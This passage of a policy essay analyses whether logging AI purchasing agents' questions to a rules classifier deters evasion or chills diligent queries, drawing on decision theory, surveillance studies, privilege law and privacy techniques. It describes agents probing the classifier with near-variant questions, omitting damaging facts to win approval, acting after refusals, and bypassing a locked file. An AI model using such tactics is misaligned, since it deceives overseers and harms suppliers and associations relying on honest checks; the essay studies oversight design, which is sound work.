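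A gate's record also can't show how often an agent would have asked if asking had been optional. The closest evidence probably comes from the handover tool, which agents could use or ignore. With the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra used it in 94 percent of the runs that needed outside help, while the smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models used it in 20 percent. However, these were requests for help with a fault, not questions about what a rule permits.

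An operator's settings can affect this too. According to Anthropic, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on it asking. If a purchasing agent rarely consulted the association's classifier, the cause might be the model the retailer chose or a setting meant to save time, and neither would appear in the query log.

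## Does recording questions discourage legitimate ones?

An agent may also ask fewer questions because someone records them. A chilling effect occurs when people or agents give up lawful conduct because someone is watching. Here the lawful conduct is asking whether an act is permitted. The effect is stronger when the asker has less to gain from an answer or more to lose from the record.

### What an answer is worth

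In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

The proof compares deciding now with asking first. Let P(*e*) be the probability of getting answer *e*, and let EU(*A*|*e*) be the expected utility of act *A* given that answer. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

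Deciding now: max over *A* of [ Σ P(*e*) × EU(*A*|*e*) ]

Asking first: Σ P(*e*) × [ max over *A* of EU(*A*|*e*) ]

An agent that decides now has to choose a single act to cover every possible answer, while an agent that asks first can choose a different act for each. Asking first can't lower the agent's expected payoff, because the agent could always ignore the answer. It raises the expected payoff only if some answer would change what the agent does.

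*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. Two of them matter here: that asking has no downside of its own, and that it doesn't change the results of the acts. A query log can break both, because the question might get the agent flagged, and going ahead after a recorded "not permitted" is riskier than going ahead without having asked.

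Suppose dropping a supplier is worth 10 units to the retailer, where a unit is $100. There is a 20 percent chance that the trade association's rules forbid it, in which case dropping the supplier costs 40 units. Acting without asking yields 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 units on average. Asking first and acting only on a "permitted" yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, assuming the classifier is always right. The answer is worth the difference, 6 units.

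If sending the question costs 0.1 units, the agent still gains 5.9 units by asking. An innocent agent stops asking only when the chance of being wrongly flagged, multiplied by the harm of a flag, exceeds 5.9. At a 1 percent chance, the harm must exceed 590 units, or $59,000, so the $50,000 sanction considered earlier would not quite be enough to stop it from asking.

But the answer is worth much less when the agent is already fairly sure of the rule:

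| Chance that the act is forbidden | Without asking | Asking first | Value of the answer | Flag harm that stops the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 140 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 590 |
| 50% | 0 (doesn't act) | 5 | 5 | 490 |
| 90% | 0 (doesn't act) | 1 | 1 | 90 |

The last column again assumes a 1 percent chance of a wrongful flag and a question cost of 0.1. A log would therefore discourage routine checks first. Each check matters little, but there are probably many of them, and some would catch a mistake.

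Weak enforcement also makes questions easier to discourage. If most violations go unnoticed and the retailer therefore expects to lose only 15 from a forbidden act, acting without asking yields 7 and the answer is worth only 1. The association and the supplier may still suffer the full harm, but the retailer won't take it into account when deciding whether to ask.

A log can also make asking more attractive, because a recorded "permitted" is evidence of good faith. If that evidence is worth 1 unit to the retailer in a later dispute, an 80 percent chance of getting it adds 0.8 units to the value of asking. But the log may also expose the retailer's plans, a risk that confidentiality could reduce.

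### When a log deters evasion more than diligence

An agent that would go ahead whatever the classifier answered gains nothing from the answer, so even the 0.1 penalty for a query is enough to stop it from asking. Recording queries doesn't deter this agent, because it wouldn't have asked anyway.

An agent looking for cover does gain from asking. Suppose the purchasing agent still wants to please the official at 10:09, which it values at 10. Acting without an approval would bring a penalty of 40, so it would give up the plan and get 0. If an approved description fools investigators nine times out of ten, the expected penalty falls to 4 and the act is worth 6. Subtracting 0.1 for asking the question leaves the agent with a gain of 5.9.

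A diligent agent could gain just as much from the same question if its second reason also has a 20 percent chance of being forbidden. A monitor that matches questions by operator, supplier and act would always flag both agents, so any penalty for the flag alone would deter both or neither. With the earlier figures, a $500 pause would stop neither agent from asking, and a $50,000 sanction would stop both.

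The association can tell the two agents apart only with information from outside the log. Suppose it imposes a sanction only when the approved description doesn't match the facts, which happens to 40 percent of evasive agents and 2 percent of diligent ones. The evasive agent stops asking when the sanction exceeds 5.9 / 0.4, or about 15 units ($1,500). The diligent agent stops only above 5.9 / 0.02, or 295 units ($29,500). A sanction between these amounts deters only the evasive agent, while $50,000 would still deter both. If confusion raises the diligent agents' mismatch rate to 20 percent, the upper limit falls to $2,950.

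In general, a penalty can deter evasion while leaving diligence alone only if

*f*ₑ / *f*ᵈ > *V*ₑ / *V*ᵈ

where *f* is the chance of being penalized, *V* is what the question is worth, and the subscripts stand for the evasive and the diligent agent. The left side is the likelihood ratio of whatever triggers the penalty. If the evasive agent has ten times as much to gain, a ratio of 20 is still enough, but a ratio of 2 isn't.

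Recording can cause as many violations as it prevents even if it discourages few innocent questions, because evasive questions are probably rare. Suppose agents send the classifier 10,000 questions, of which 10 are evasive. If recording deters all 10, it prevents at most 10 violations. If it also leads innocent agents to skip 50 questions and act anyway, and a fifth of those acts are forbidden, it adds 10 violations. On these assumptions, recording reduces violations only if it discourages fewer than about 0.5 percent of innocent questions. If 1 question in 50 were evasive, the limit would be about 10 percent.

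This calculation somewhat understates the log's value, because it treats all violations as equally bad and ignores the log's use in catching agents afterwards. It still suggests how large a chilling effect would have to be to matter.

### Wikipedia and Google after June 2013

The best-known measurements concern people. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about online surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, and measured the sudden drop between them. He did the same for several comparison groups:

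| Articles | Immediate drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | Over 30% |
| The same without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 that raters found most privacy-sensitive, after removing outliers | About 26% |
| Domestic security, after removing outliers | About 19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

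Penney excluded the Hamas article from most of his analyses because two wars in Gaza had briefly sent its traffic far above normal. Views of the other articles grew by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. He interprets this reversal as a possible lasting effect.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Penney subtracts the 15 percent drop across English Wikipedia, which leaves about 10 percentage points. The drop for the most sensitive topics is only 7 points larger than the drop for the domestic security articles. When he corrects for the correlation between successive months, those two drops become 25 and 7 percent, a difference of 18 points. All three estimates are consistent with a chilling effect, but a range of 7 to 18 points is wide for a single event.

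The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises the study's careful use of data and statistics but points out that Penney counted only desktop views, which mobile views were gradually replacing. This gradual shift can't easily explain the sudden drop in June, though it may account for some of the later decline. The security articles showed no similar reversal, which is some evidence against the shift to mobile as an explanation.

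*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used the same event to study Google searches. It tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries, using independent ratings of each term's sensitivity. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, US searches for terms that might interest the government fell by 5 percent, while a control list of popular terms didn't show the same change.

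StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a claim that Americans had "stopped searching on forbidden words" a "wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

Both studies measured how people reacted to news that a government might be monitoring them. An agent's operator would know that the log exists, and would worry less about terrorism investigations than about regulators, competitors and lawsuits. Neither study measured how firms react to having their questions recorded, and firms could react more or less strongly than the people studied.

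### A randomized experiment

A study of a single historical event can't rule out every other cause. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a randomized experiment. Over six weeks, the researchers sent 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, a participant had a 70 percent chance of getting a version that mentioned data surveillance. For example, one control article described new abortion bans in US states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that someone could use the data against them.

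Participants then said whether they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic, and those who did had to paste in a link they had found. Reading about surveillance multiplied the odds that participants would search by 0.87. If 70 percent would otherwise have searched, about 67 percent would do so after reading about surveillance. Comfort with sharing an opinion also fell, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale.

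The effect is small, but the treatment raised participants' sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, so they already felt fairly watched without it. In later focus groups, some participants thought they held back more in everyday life than in the study, partly because they trusted the university running it. In a few results, people instead became more comfortable after reading about surveillance. Festic and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been asserting a freedom they felt was under threat.

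Their review of earlier research also shows that people discouraged from asking a question in one place sometimes ask it elsewhere. Rosso and colleagues found that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, gained traffic after the Snowden revelations. If an agent takes a question elsewhere instead of to a conduct classifier, asking still helps the agent, but the classifier's log is incomplete.

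### Chatbots that other people can read

Chatbots are a closer comparison to a classifier than search engines are, because people describe their situation to a chatbot in much more detail. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36 users. Thirty of the 36 admitted reading other people's chats.

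In one study of people who shared a subscription, users who expected someone else to read their chats wrote more politely, avoided sensitive subjects, left out details or deleted chats afterwards. Some opened separate free accounts for private questions. One participant described considering a personal question and then not asking it. The study doesn't show how many questions people gave up, and its sample wasn't representative. The readers were also friends, relatives and strangers sharing the subscription, not investigators.

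The details that agents leave out of their questions may matter more for a query log than the questions they never ask. An innocent operator might have its agents omit the official's message because it would look bad in a lawsuit. The classifier would then judge the action without a relevant fact and might wrongly approve it. In the log, the agent would also look like one that had learned to evade the classifier by omitting that fact. A chilling effect would therefore weaken the evidence the association was collecting.

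*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that many survey respondents willingly discussed sensitive topics with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about chatbot privacy. They may still have asked less than they would have without a record.

The estimates above range from about 3 to 18 percentage points, far more than the 0.5 percent limit in the calculation. However, they apply to sensitive topics, and most questions about suppliers are presumably not sensitive. If 1 consultation in 20 is sensitive and recording discourages a tenth of those, the overall loss is 0.5 percent, equal to the limit. An association that kept a log without measuring how many consultations it discouraged couldn't tell whether the log was preventing violations or causing them.

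### Three ways to chill an agent

An AI agent might ask fewer questions even if it doesn't feel embarrassed or afraid. Its operator could tell it not to ask, training could make it less likely to ask, or it could reason that a recorded question is risky.

The most immediate concern is probably that cautious operators will tell their agents not to consult the classifier. A retailer's lawyers might decide that any recorded "not permitted" is a liability and add that instruction for every purchasing agent. Among people, some would keep asking after others stopped, but a firm's agents could all stop within a day. A narrower instruction, to consult the classifier only when a violation seems likely, would eliminate the routine checks in the table above.

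Such an instruction would probably often work, since a written rule kept two of three coding agents from ever getting around a locked file. That rule did not concern recorded questions, but agents would be unlikely to ignore an instruction that also saved them time.

Training could make an agent ask fewer questions even if nobody intended it, for instance if runs with a question tended to earn lower rewards. This could happen without the agent knowing that a log existed, and it could be harder to reverse than chilling caused by an operator's instructions. If the association adopted a use limit (a rule against using the log to punish askers), an operator could change its instructions the same day. A model that had learned not to ask would continue to avoid asking until someone retrained it or gave it strong enough instructions to the contrary.

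The third way requires the agent to know or suspect that someone records its questions. A capable agent could then work out for itself that a recorded question might hurt its operator in court, and decide not to ask. It could also send needless questions to look careful, which would fill the log with easy approvals.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) offers a useful way to study this question. It told some language models that human researchers at a university were observing and recording their responses. Others got the same message with no mention of a university, or with an automated AI auditor as the only observer. In another condition, it told the models that university researchers were the intended audience but that nobody was monitoring the session. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of being monitored from the effect of who is watching or reading.

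The same design would work for consultations. Researchers could give purchasing agents identical cases, tell some of them that the classifier keeps a log, and vary whether the operator, the association or a court could read it. They should count the questions the agents ask and check which facts they leave out. Cases with about a 5 percent chance of a violation would be especially informative, because an agent has little to gain from asking and a slight deterrent could stop it. The agents would have to believe the scenario is real work, which may be difficult with models like GPT-6 Astra that often recognize a simulation.

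## Should an agent's questions be confidential, as legal advice is?

People would also ask their lawyers fewer questions if an opponent could read them. Because of attorney-client privilege, a court normally can't force a client or a lawyer to reveal what they said to each other. If an agent's questions had the same protection, operators would have less reason to keep their agents from asking them, but investigators would lose much of the evidence that makes a query log useful.

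### What the privilege covers

The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the purpose of attorney-client privilege is "to encourage full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients". A lawyer who hears only some of the facts gives worse advice, and a badly advised client is more likely to break the law by mistake.

In Upjohn Co. v. United States, tax officials wanted records of an internal investigation by the company's lawyers. A lower court had protected only the lawyers' conversations with the "control group", the senior people who direct a company. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. An AI purchasing agent also has facts its managers may never see, so the same reasoning would favor protecting its questions if a court treated the agent's messages as the company's own.

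The privilege protects communications, not the facts in them. If the retailer's consultations were privileged, an investigator could still demand the official's message, the delivery records and the purchase orders, but not the two questions, their times or the answers.

Clients lose the privilege if they seek advice in order to commit a crime or fraud. This can be hard to prove without reading the conversation. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed judges to read disputed communications privately, but only after the party that wants them shows a factual basis for believing they may reveal such a purpose.

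English courts have a similar "iniquity exception". L&E Global (2019), an alliance of employment law firms, describes a case in which an employee, Curless, wanted to use leaked legal advice about making him redundant. The court found that employment lawyers give such advice "day in, day out" to employers who consider someone an underperformer, rightly or wrongly, so the advice stayed privileged. The purchasing agent's 10:09 question would present the same difficulty, because asking whether a second ground is sufficient is an ordinary request for advice unless someone can show that the ground is a pretext.

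The crime-fraud exception also depends on what the client intended when asking. A client who asks in good faith whether an act is legal, is told it isn't, and later does it anyway may keep the privilege for that conversation. When an agent does something after a classifier has told it the act is not permitted, that answer is the strongest evidence of intent a query log can contain. A privilege modeled on legal advice could keep it confidential.

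### Whether confidentiality increases compliance

The Court in *Upjohn* assumed that confidential advice leads people to obey the law more. Shavell (1988), in *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts*, examined the economic questions behind this assumption, namely when people seek advice before acting, whether that is good for society, and whether the advice should be confidential. Shavell (1998), in *Legal Advice*, defines legal advice as covering legal rules, the probability and size of sanctions, and legal procedure. Information about sanctions can reduce compliance.

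Suppose a forbidden act is worth 10 units to a client, who doesn't act because they guess that the expected penalty is 15. A lawyer then explains that inspections are rare and the expected penalty is only 6, so the client acts, for an expected gain of 4. If a court could read the conversation and add an expected 5 units for a knowing violation, the expected penalty would be 11 and the client would not act.

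A conduct classifier gives no information about penalties, so confidentiality is less dangerous for its answers than for a lawyer's. But agents may be readier to defy a "not permitted" if nobody can prove they received it. Let *d*₁ be the share of refused agents that go ahead when consultations are confidential, *d*₂ the share when they are recorded, and *s* the share of questions that recording discourages. If agents that don't ask simply act, confidentiality leads to fewer violations when

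*s* > (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₂)

If 10 percent of refused agents would act anyway when questions are confidential, and 2 percent would when questions are recorded, confidentiality is better once recording discourages more than about 8 percent of questions. If those rates are 3 and 2 percent, the threshold is about 1 percent. The share of acts that are forbidden doesn't affect the threshold, provided it is the same for the questions agents skip as for the ones they ask. If the skipped questions are routine and concern forbidden acts half as often, the threshold roughly doubles.

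Nobody has measured these defiance rates for consultations, but two of the three models in the locked-file tests never broke the written rule. Recording would prevent almost no defiance by agents like them. If recording halved Kimi K3's defiance rate of 13 percent, it would reduce violations unless it discouraged more than about 7 percent of questions.

More questions aren't always better, either. *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) compares how much advice people want about future acts with how much is good for society. Under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, the two amounts match if the advice is about liability that the legal system determines correctly. Under a negligence rule, where people pay only if they were careless, they want too much advice. Under both rules, they also want too much advice when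 it identifies errors that the legal system is likely to make.

An agent that sends near-variants until the classifier makes a mistake is seeking this last kind of advice. Confidentiality would make that advice easier to get. The result also somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that operators should be strictly liable for false descriptions, although Kaplow and Shavell modeled accidents rather than answers from a classifier.

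Some critics doubt that clients need confidentiality to be frank. Leslie argues in *The Costs of Confidentiality and the Purpose of Privilege* that most clients, especially companies, already have strong reasons to tell their lawyers the truth, because legal mistakes can cost them millions. The privilege therefore keeps unusually reliable evidence out of court. This objection is strongest for big decisions. The answer to an agent's routine check is worth little to the operator, so a small deterrent can stop the check, and confidentiality probably matters more.

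### The 2026 chatbot rulings

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense. He did so after receiving a grand jury subpoena, when he knew he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read the documents.

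The privilege requires a confidential communication between a client and an attorney for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that at least two of these elements were missing. Claude is not an attorney, and the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff thought the third element, the purpose of legal advice, was harder to decide, but Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

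Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an outside expert can, if they had directed Heppner to use it. A retailer could try to rely on this by having its lawyers run its AI agent's consultations, but it isn't clear that one standing instruction would cover thousands of automated questions.

The work-product doctrine separately protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff denied Heppner this protection too, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy. On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Patti (2026), a magistrate judge in Michigan, took a different view in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*. Sohyon Warner was suing without a lawyer, and the defendants had asked for everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti rejected the request as too late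 and added that the doctrine would have protected the material anyway. A litigant waives that protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti found that using ChatGPT wasn't such a disclosure, since such programs are "tools, not persons".

Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, agreed with Patti and distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds. Heppner's case was criminal, while the federal civil rules protect material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. Heppner had also acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. Braswell reasoned that people don't give up all privacy by sending information through a company's servers, because otherwise nobody with an email account would have any privacy. Still, she required the plaintiff to name the AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential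 information, so that the employer could find out whether the information was safe.

The closest parallel to a demand for a classifier's log is the New York case *Assini v Hayward*, in which the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI instead of the man who had typed the prompts. Fischer (2026) found Braswell's reasoning persuasive and quashed the subpoena. The day before, the Texas Business Court had protected another litigant's ChatGPT conversations, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*.

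The protection has limits. Costello and Tierney (2026) report in *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* that a Massachusetts judge ordered a plaintiff to hand over documents that his romantic partner had made with ChatGPT. Gregg and Clinton (2026) wrote in July, in *AI Discovery After Heppner*, that it was uncertain how courts would treat AI material from people who do have lawyers.

All of these people were preparing for litigation. Kaplow and Shavell (1990), in *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed*, observe that advice at that stage has no clear effect on how much information a tribunal receives. An agent questions a conduct classifier before acting, when an answer can still prevent a violation. That is a better reason for confidentiality, but the work-product doctrine wouldn't ordinarily apply, because a routine question about a supplier isn't preparation for a lawsuit. The retailer would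 have to rely on attorney-client privilege, and *Heppner* weighs against that claim.

*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark defendant who gave OpenAI's Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files on his own drive. He argued that he had never uploaded anything. On December 2, 2026, the magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files, and that the defendant had violated the case's protective order by not first certifying the required safeguards. A retailer whose agent describes a supplier's confidential terms to a classifier might likewise breach a promise to that supplier.

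The other decision concerned an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she reviewed. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them. An operator that offers a classifier's "permitted" answer as evidence of good faith could similarly be asked to produce the questions the agent put to it.

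### A bill for an AI privilege

Legislators could create the protection that Heppner lacked. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a person's communication with an AI privileged if the same request to a human professional would be privileged. In remarks quoted by News From The States, the bill's sponsor, Kolodin, argued that people need to "lay out all of the applicable facts" to get good advice, including things they may have done wrong.

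The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) records that the House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 in February. The Senate Judiciary Committee held the bill on March 11, the last action listed by the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026).

Even if the bill became law, it might not help the purchasing agent. A court would have to treat the agent's question as the retailer's, then decide which human professional the classifier resembled. A question to the retailer's own lawyer would be privileged, but one to an official of the trade association probably wouldn't be. The crime-fraud exception would presumably apply too, since a client who asks a lawyer for help with a fraud has no privilege.

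### Why a classifier resembles a regulator more than a lawyer

A lawyer works for the client. In *Heppner*, Rakoff quotes the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which for a client means one with a lawyer who owes them duties and faces discipline for breaking them. The association's classifier has no such duties to the retailer. It only has to answer correctly, and it answers the supplier's agent or a competitor's in the same way.

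A good lawyer also asks about facts the client has left out, and may suggest a lawful way to reach the same goal, whereas a conduct classifier only judges the description it receives. The classifier still needs a frank description, so the argument in *Upjohn* partly applies. But it rarely needs the agent's identity, because the answer should be the same for everyone. An agent could therefore ask anonymously, which a lawyer's client can't easily do.

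The greatest difference is that the classifier may belong to whoever enforces the rules. A lawyer sides with the client against the enforcer, but an agent that queries the enforcer's classifier tells a potential adversary what it plans. Under the test that Patti and Braswell used, that disclosure would waive even work-product protection. Hadfield and Weingast's original model avoids the problem because the third party only classifies conduct and leaves punishment to the buyers. An association that wanted its members to ask freely could similarly withhold the log from its disciplinary staff.

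Government bodies that answer questions about their own rules face the same conflict, but they have handled it differently. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues letter rulings, which apply tax law to a transaction that a taxpayer describes. A taxpayer who expects an unfavorable ruling can withdraw the request, but under IRS procedures the office handling it will generally notify the officials who could audit that taxpayer, and may give them its views on the issue. Someone who files a later request must disclose any earlier one on the same or a similar issue, even if it was withdrawn. The IRS reissues these procedures every year, so the details can change.

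The disclosure requirement would work well for near-variants. If the association required an agent to mention earlier refusals concerning the same supplier, the purchasing agent's 10:09 question would have had to include the 10:02 answer. A diligent agent could comply easily, and the classifier could assess whether the official's message still played any part in the decision. An agent that hid the refusal would have made a false statement that the association could check against its own log.

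The ethics committee of the US House of Representatives gives House members more protection. By statute, the committee can't open an investigation based on information that a member provides when seeking advice about future conduct, if the member then acts in good faith and follows the committee's written advice. The statute limits how the committee may use the request but lets the committee keep it, and it doesn't protect a member who ignores the advice.

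Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, offers an anonymous online tool for working out whether a worker counts as employed or self-employed for tax purposes. The authority stands by the result if the user answered accurately and followed its guidance. Users can keep a copy of the result as proof, so the authority doesn't need a record of who asked.

### Four ways to treat the log

An association could use its query log without restriction, limit its use, treat it as privileged with an exception for wrongdoing, or keep no log. The table shows how each choice would affect the purchasing agent's two questions.

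| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | Both questions are available as evidence, and a monitor can flag them at once | Cautious operators stop their agents from asking |
| Use limit | Operators that follow the answers can ask safely, and the association can still study the log | Some evasive questions are protected, and outsiders may not have to respect the limit |
| Privilege with an exception | Courts and regulators are normally kept out too | It needs support in law, and the refusal at 10:02 may stay hidden |
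| No log | There is nothing to demand or leak | No near-variants can be found, and operators can show only the answers that help them |

Full use makes most sense for a gate, because the agent can't avoid the classifier by skipping an awkward question. The operator might still choose a product without a gate. For an advisory classifier, full use has to deter enough defiance to make up for the questions it discourages, and nobody has shown that it does.

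A use limit fits an advisory classifier better, but the House committee's rule would need a change. If the supplier really was late twice, the purchasing agent followed the second answer, and its protection depends on whether it acted in good faith, which the log can't establish. The association could instead protect questions as long as the operator follows the answers, its agent's descriptions are true, and the agent discloses earlier refusals. Investigators can check these conditions, mostly without determining intent. A retailer that was still acting to please the official could sometimes meet all three, and the association would have to accept those cases to get agents to ask more questions.

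The rule must also specify whether investigators may use a question as a lead. If it only bars the log as evidence, an investigator could read the 10:02 question and then collect the retailer's emails, and the retailer would gain little from the limit. The House committee's rule covers this by barring investigations based on the request. A monitor that alerts disciplinary staff to near-variants would conflict with such a rule, but the monitor could still alert the operator, who can pause the agent and check the records.

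An association's promise of confidentiality binds only the association and those who have agreed to it, so a court in another dispute could order the association to produce the log. In 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025), a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, because they were relevant to a copyright case. The people who had those conversations were not accused of anything. Technical methods can reduce what such an order would expose, but only lawmakers or courts can create a privilege that would block it.

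A privilege with an exception would give operators more security, though someone would have to decide when the exception applies. Following *Zolin*, a judge or an independent reviewer could read the log privately after seeing other evidence, such as delivery records that show the supplier was never late. The crime-fraud exception alone wouldn't be enough, because dropping a supplier to please an official may break the association's code without being a crime or fraud. The association would also need an exception for serious breaches of the code, and should probably extend it to acts that follow a clear refusal. Without that extension, an agent could ask honestly, ignore the answer and keep the question secret.

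Keeping no log gives the strongest protection, provided the association adopts the policy before a dispute arises. If it deleted records after learning of a lawsuit, it could be in the same trouble as the people who deleted chats and emails in the court cases described earlier. Without a log, operators could still use a signed, tamper-proof receipt to prove what answer the classifier gave about a particular act. But they could choose which receipts to produce, and the retailer would naturally produce the one from 10:09 and not the one from 10:02.

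A client who cites a lawyer's advice in his defense generally gives up the privilege for other conversations on the same subject. Under either a use limit or a privilege, a similar rule should apply to operators who try to rely on only the helpful answers. A retailer that cited the "permitted" answer as evidence of good faith would then have to disclose the refusal from seven minutes earlier.

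## Can query logs be analyzed without exposing operators and users?

A court can order the trade association to hand over its query log, but the association can hand over only what it has kept in readable form. The harm from a subpoena or a leak therefore depends on how the association stores and analyzes its members' questions.

An agent consults a classifier before it acts, so the log describes things that haven't happened yet. If a retailer's agent asks whether it may share prices with a rival before their merger closes, the question discloses the merger. An employee of the association who read it could trade on the news, as Fei Yan did with the takeover of Stillwater. If a regulator ran the classifier, questions about recall notices would show it which products worry the retailer. A question about a complaint may contain the customer's name. Even without seeing the text of the questions,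 a competitor who learned that the retailer had asked 400 of them about one supplier in a week could infer a lot from that.

Ordinary AI services already receive sensitive material. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports that prompts routinely contain organizational context and proprietary code, and occasionally passwords or other credentials. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists exposing a recognizable company's unannounced product plans among the harms that Anthropic's published usage data must not cause.

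### Summarizing groups of questions

One way to study a log without reading individual entries is to publish only summaries of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this with conversations between people and Claude:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. An embedding model turns the answers into vectors, and Clio groups the ones that are close together.
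3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Another model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group.
5. A final model reads the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

Clio is cheap to run, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. On about 19,500 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance, it identified the topics with 94 percent accuracy.

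A trade association would have trouble with the third step. If the minimum were 50 accounts, an association with 40 members could never publish anything. A larger association could report that many members ask about late deliveries, but questions about suppliers who had criticized an official would probably be too rare to appear.

Clio's protections also depend on models following instructions to leave out private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones. The attacker could add conversations and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. Depending on the models inside Clio, the attacker could confidently name the target's disease in 17 to 65 percent of cases, and those answers were almost always right. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, the figure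 fell to 2 percent, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Clio's final check caught none of the 163 leaks they tested it on.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because outsiders don't learn a study's questions or dates until it is over. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to examine the results of three studies, and they identified no users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attackers who can plant large numbers of conversations. Their objection is stronger for a query log, because a competitor in the same association could send unlimited consultations and would already know a lot about its target, and the log would contain far fewer questions than Claude receives.

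### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces these instructions with a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let *x* and *x*′ be two logs that are identical except that one contains an extra record, let M be a method of analysis that involves some randomness, and let *E* be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

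Pr[M(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

The inequality must hold whichever log has the extra record. When ε is small, the results look much the same with or without that record, so it is hard to tell from them whether it was there. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

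This protection barely reduces the accuracy of counts. In the earlier example, 1,059 of 100,000 sessions contained near-variants. If each session counts once and ε is 1, the association can add random noise that shifts the total by less than 1 on average, so it would still learn that about 1.06 percent of sessions contain near-variants. It could use the same method to detect a chilling effect by tracking whether members ask fewer questions after a rule change.

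Protecting a single session doesn't protect a company's strategy, though, because a large retailer may have thousands of sessions in the log. The association could instead protect each operator as a unit, counting at most 100 sessions from each. The noise would then be about 100 times larger, or roughly 9 percent of the total. The count would still be usable for a common pattern, but the noise would hide a rare one.

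Text summaries lose much more. Urania groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the group sizes, and uses noisy counts to pick keywords for each group from a fixed list. A model then writes each group's summary from those keywords alone. At the weakest privacy setting, the summaries covered 72 percent of the topics that a version without differential privacy found. At the strongest, they covered 8 percent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has used Urania to study its own users' image prompts, so the method is practical for broad questions about a very large service.

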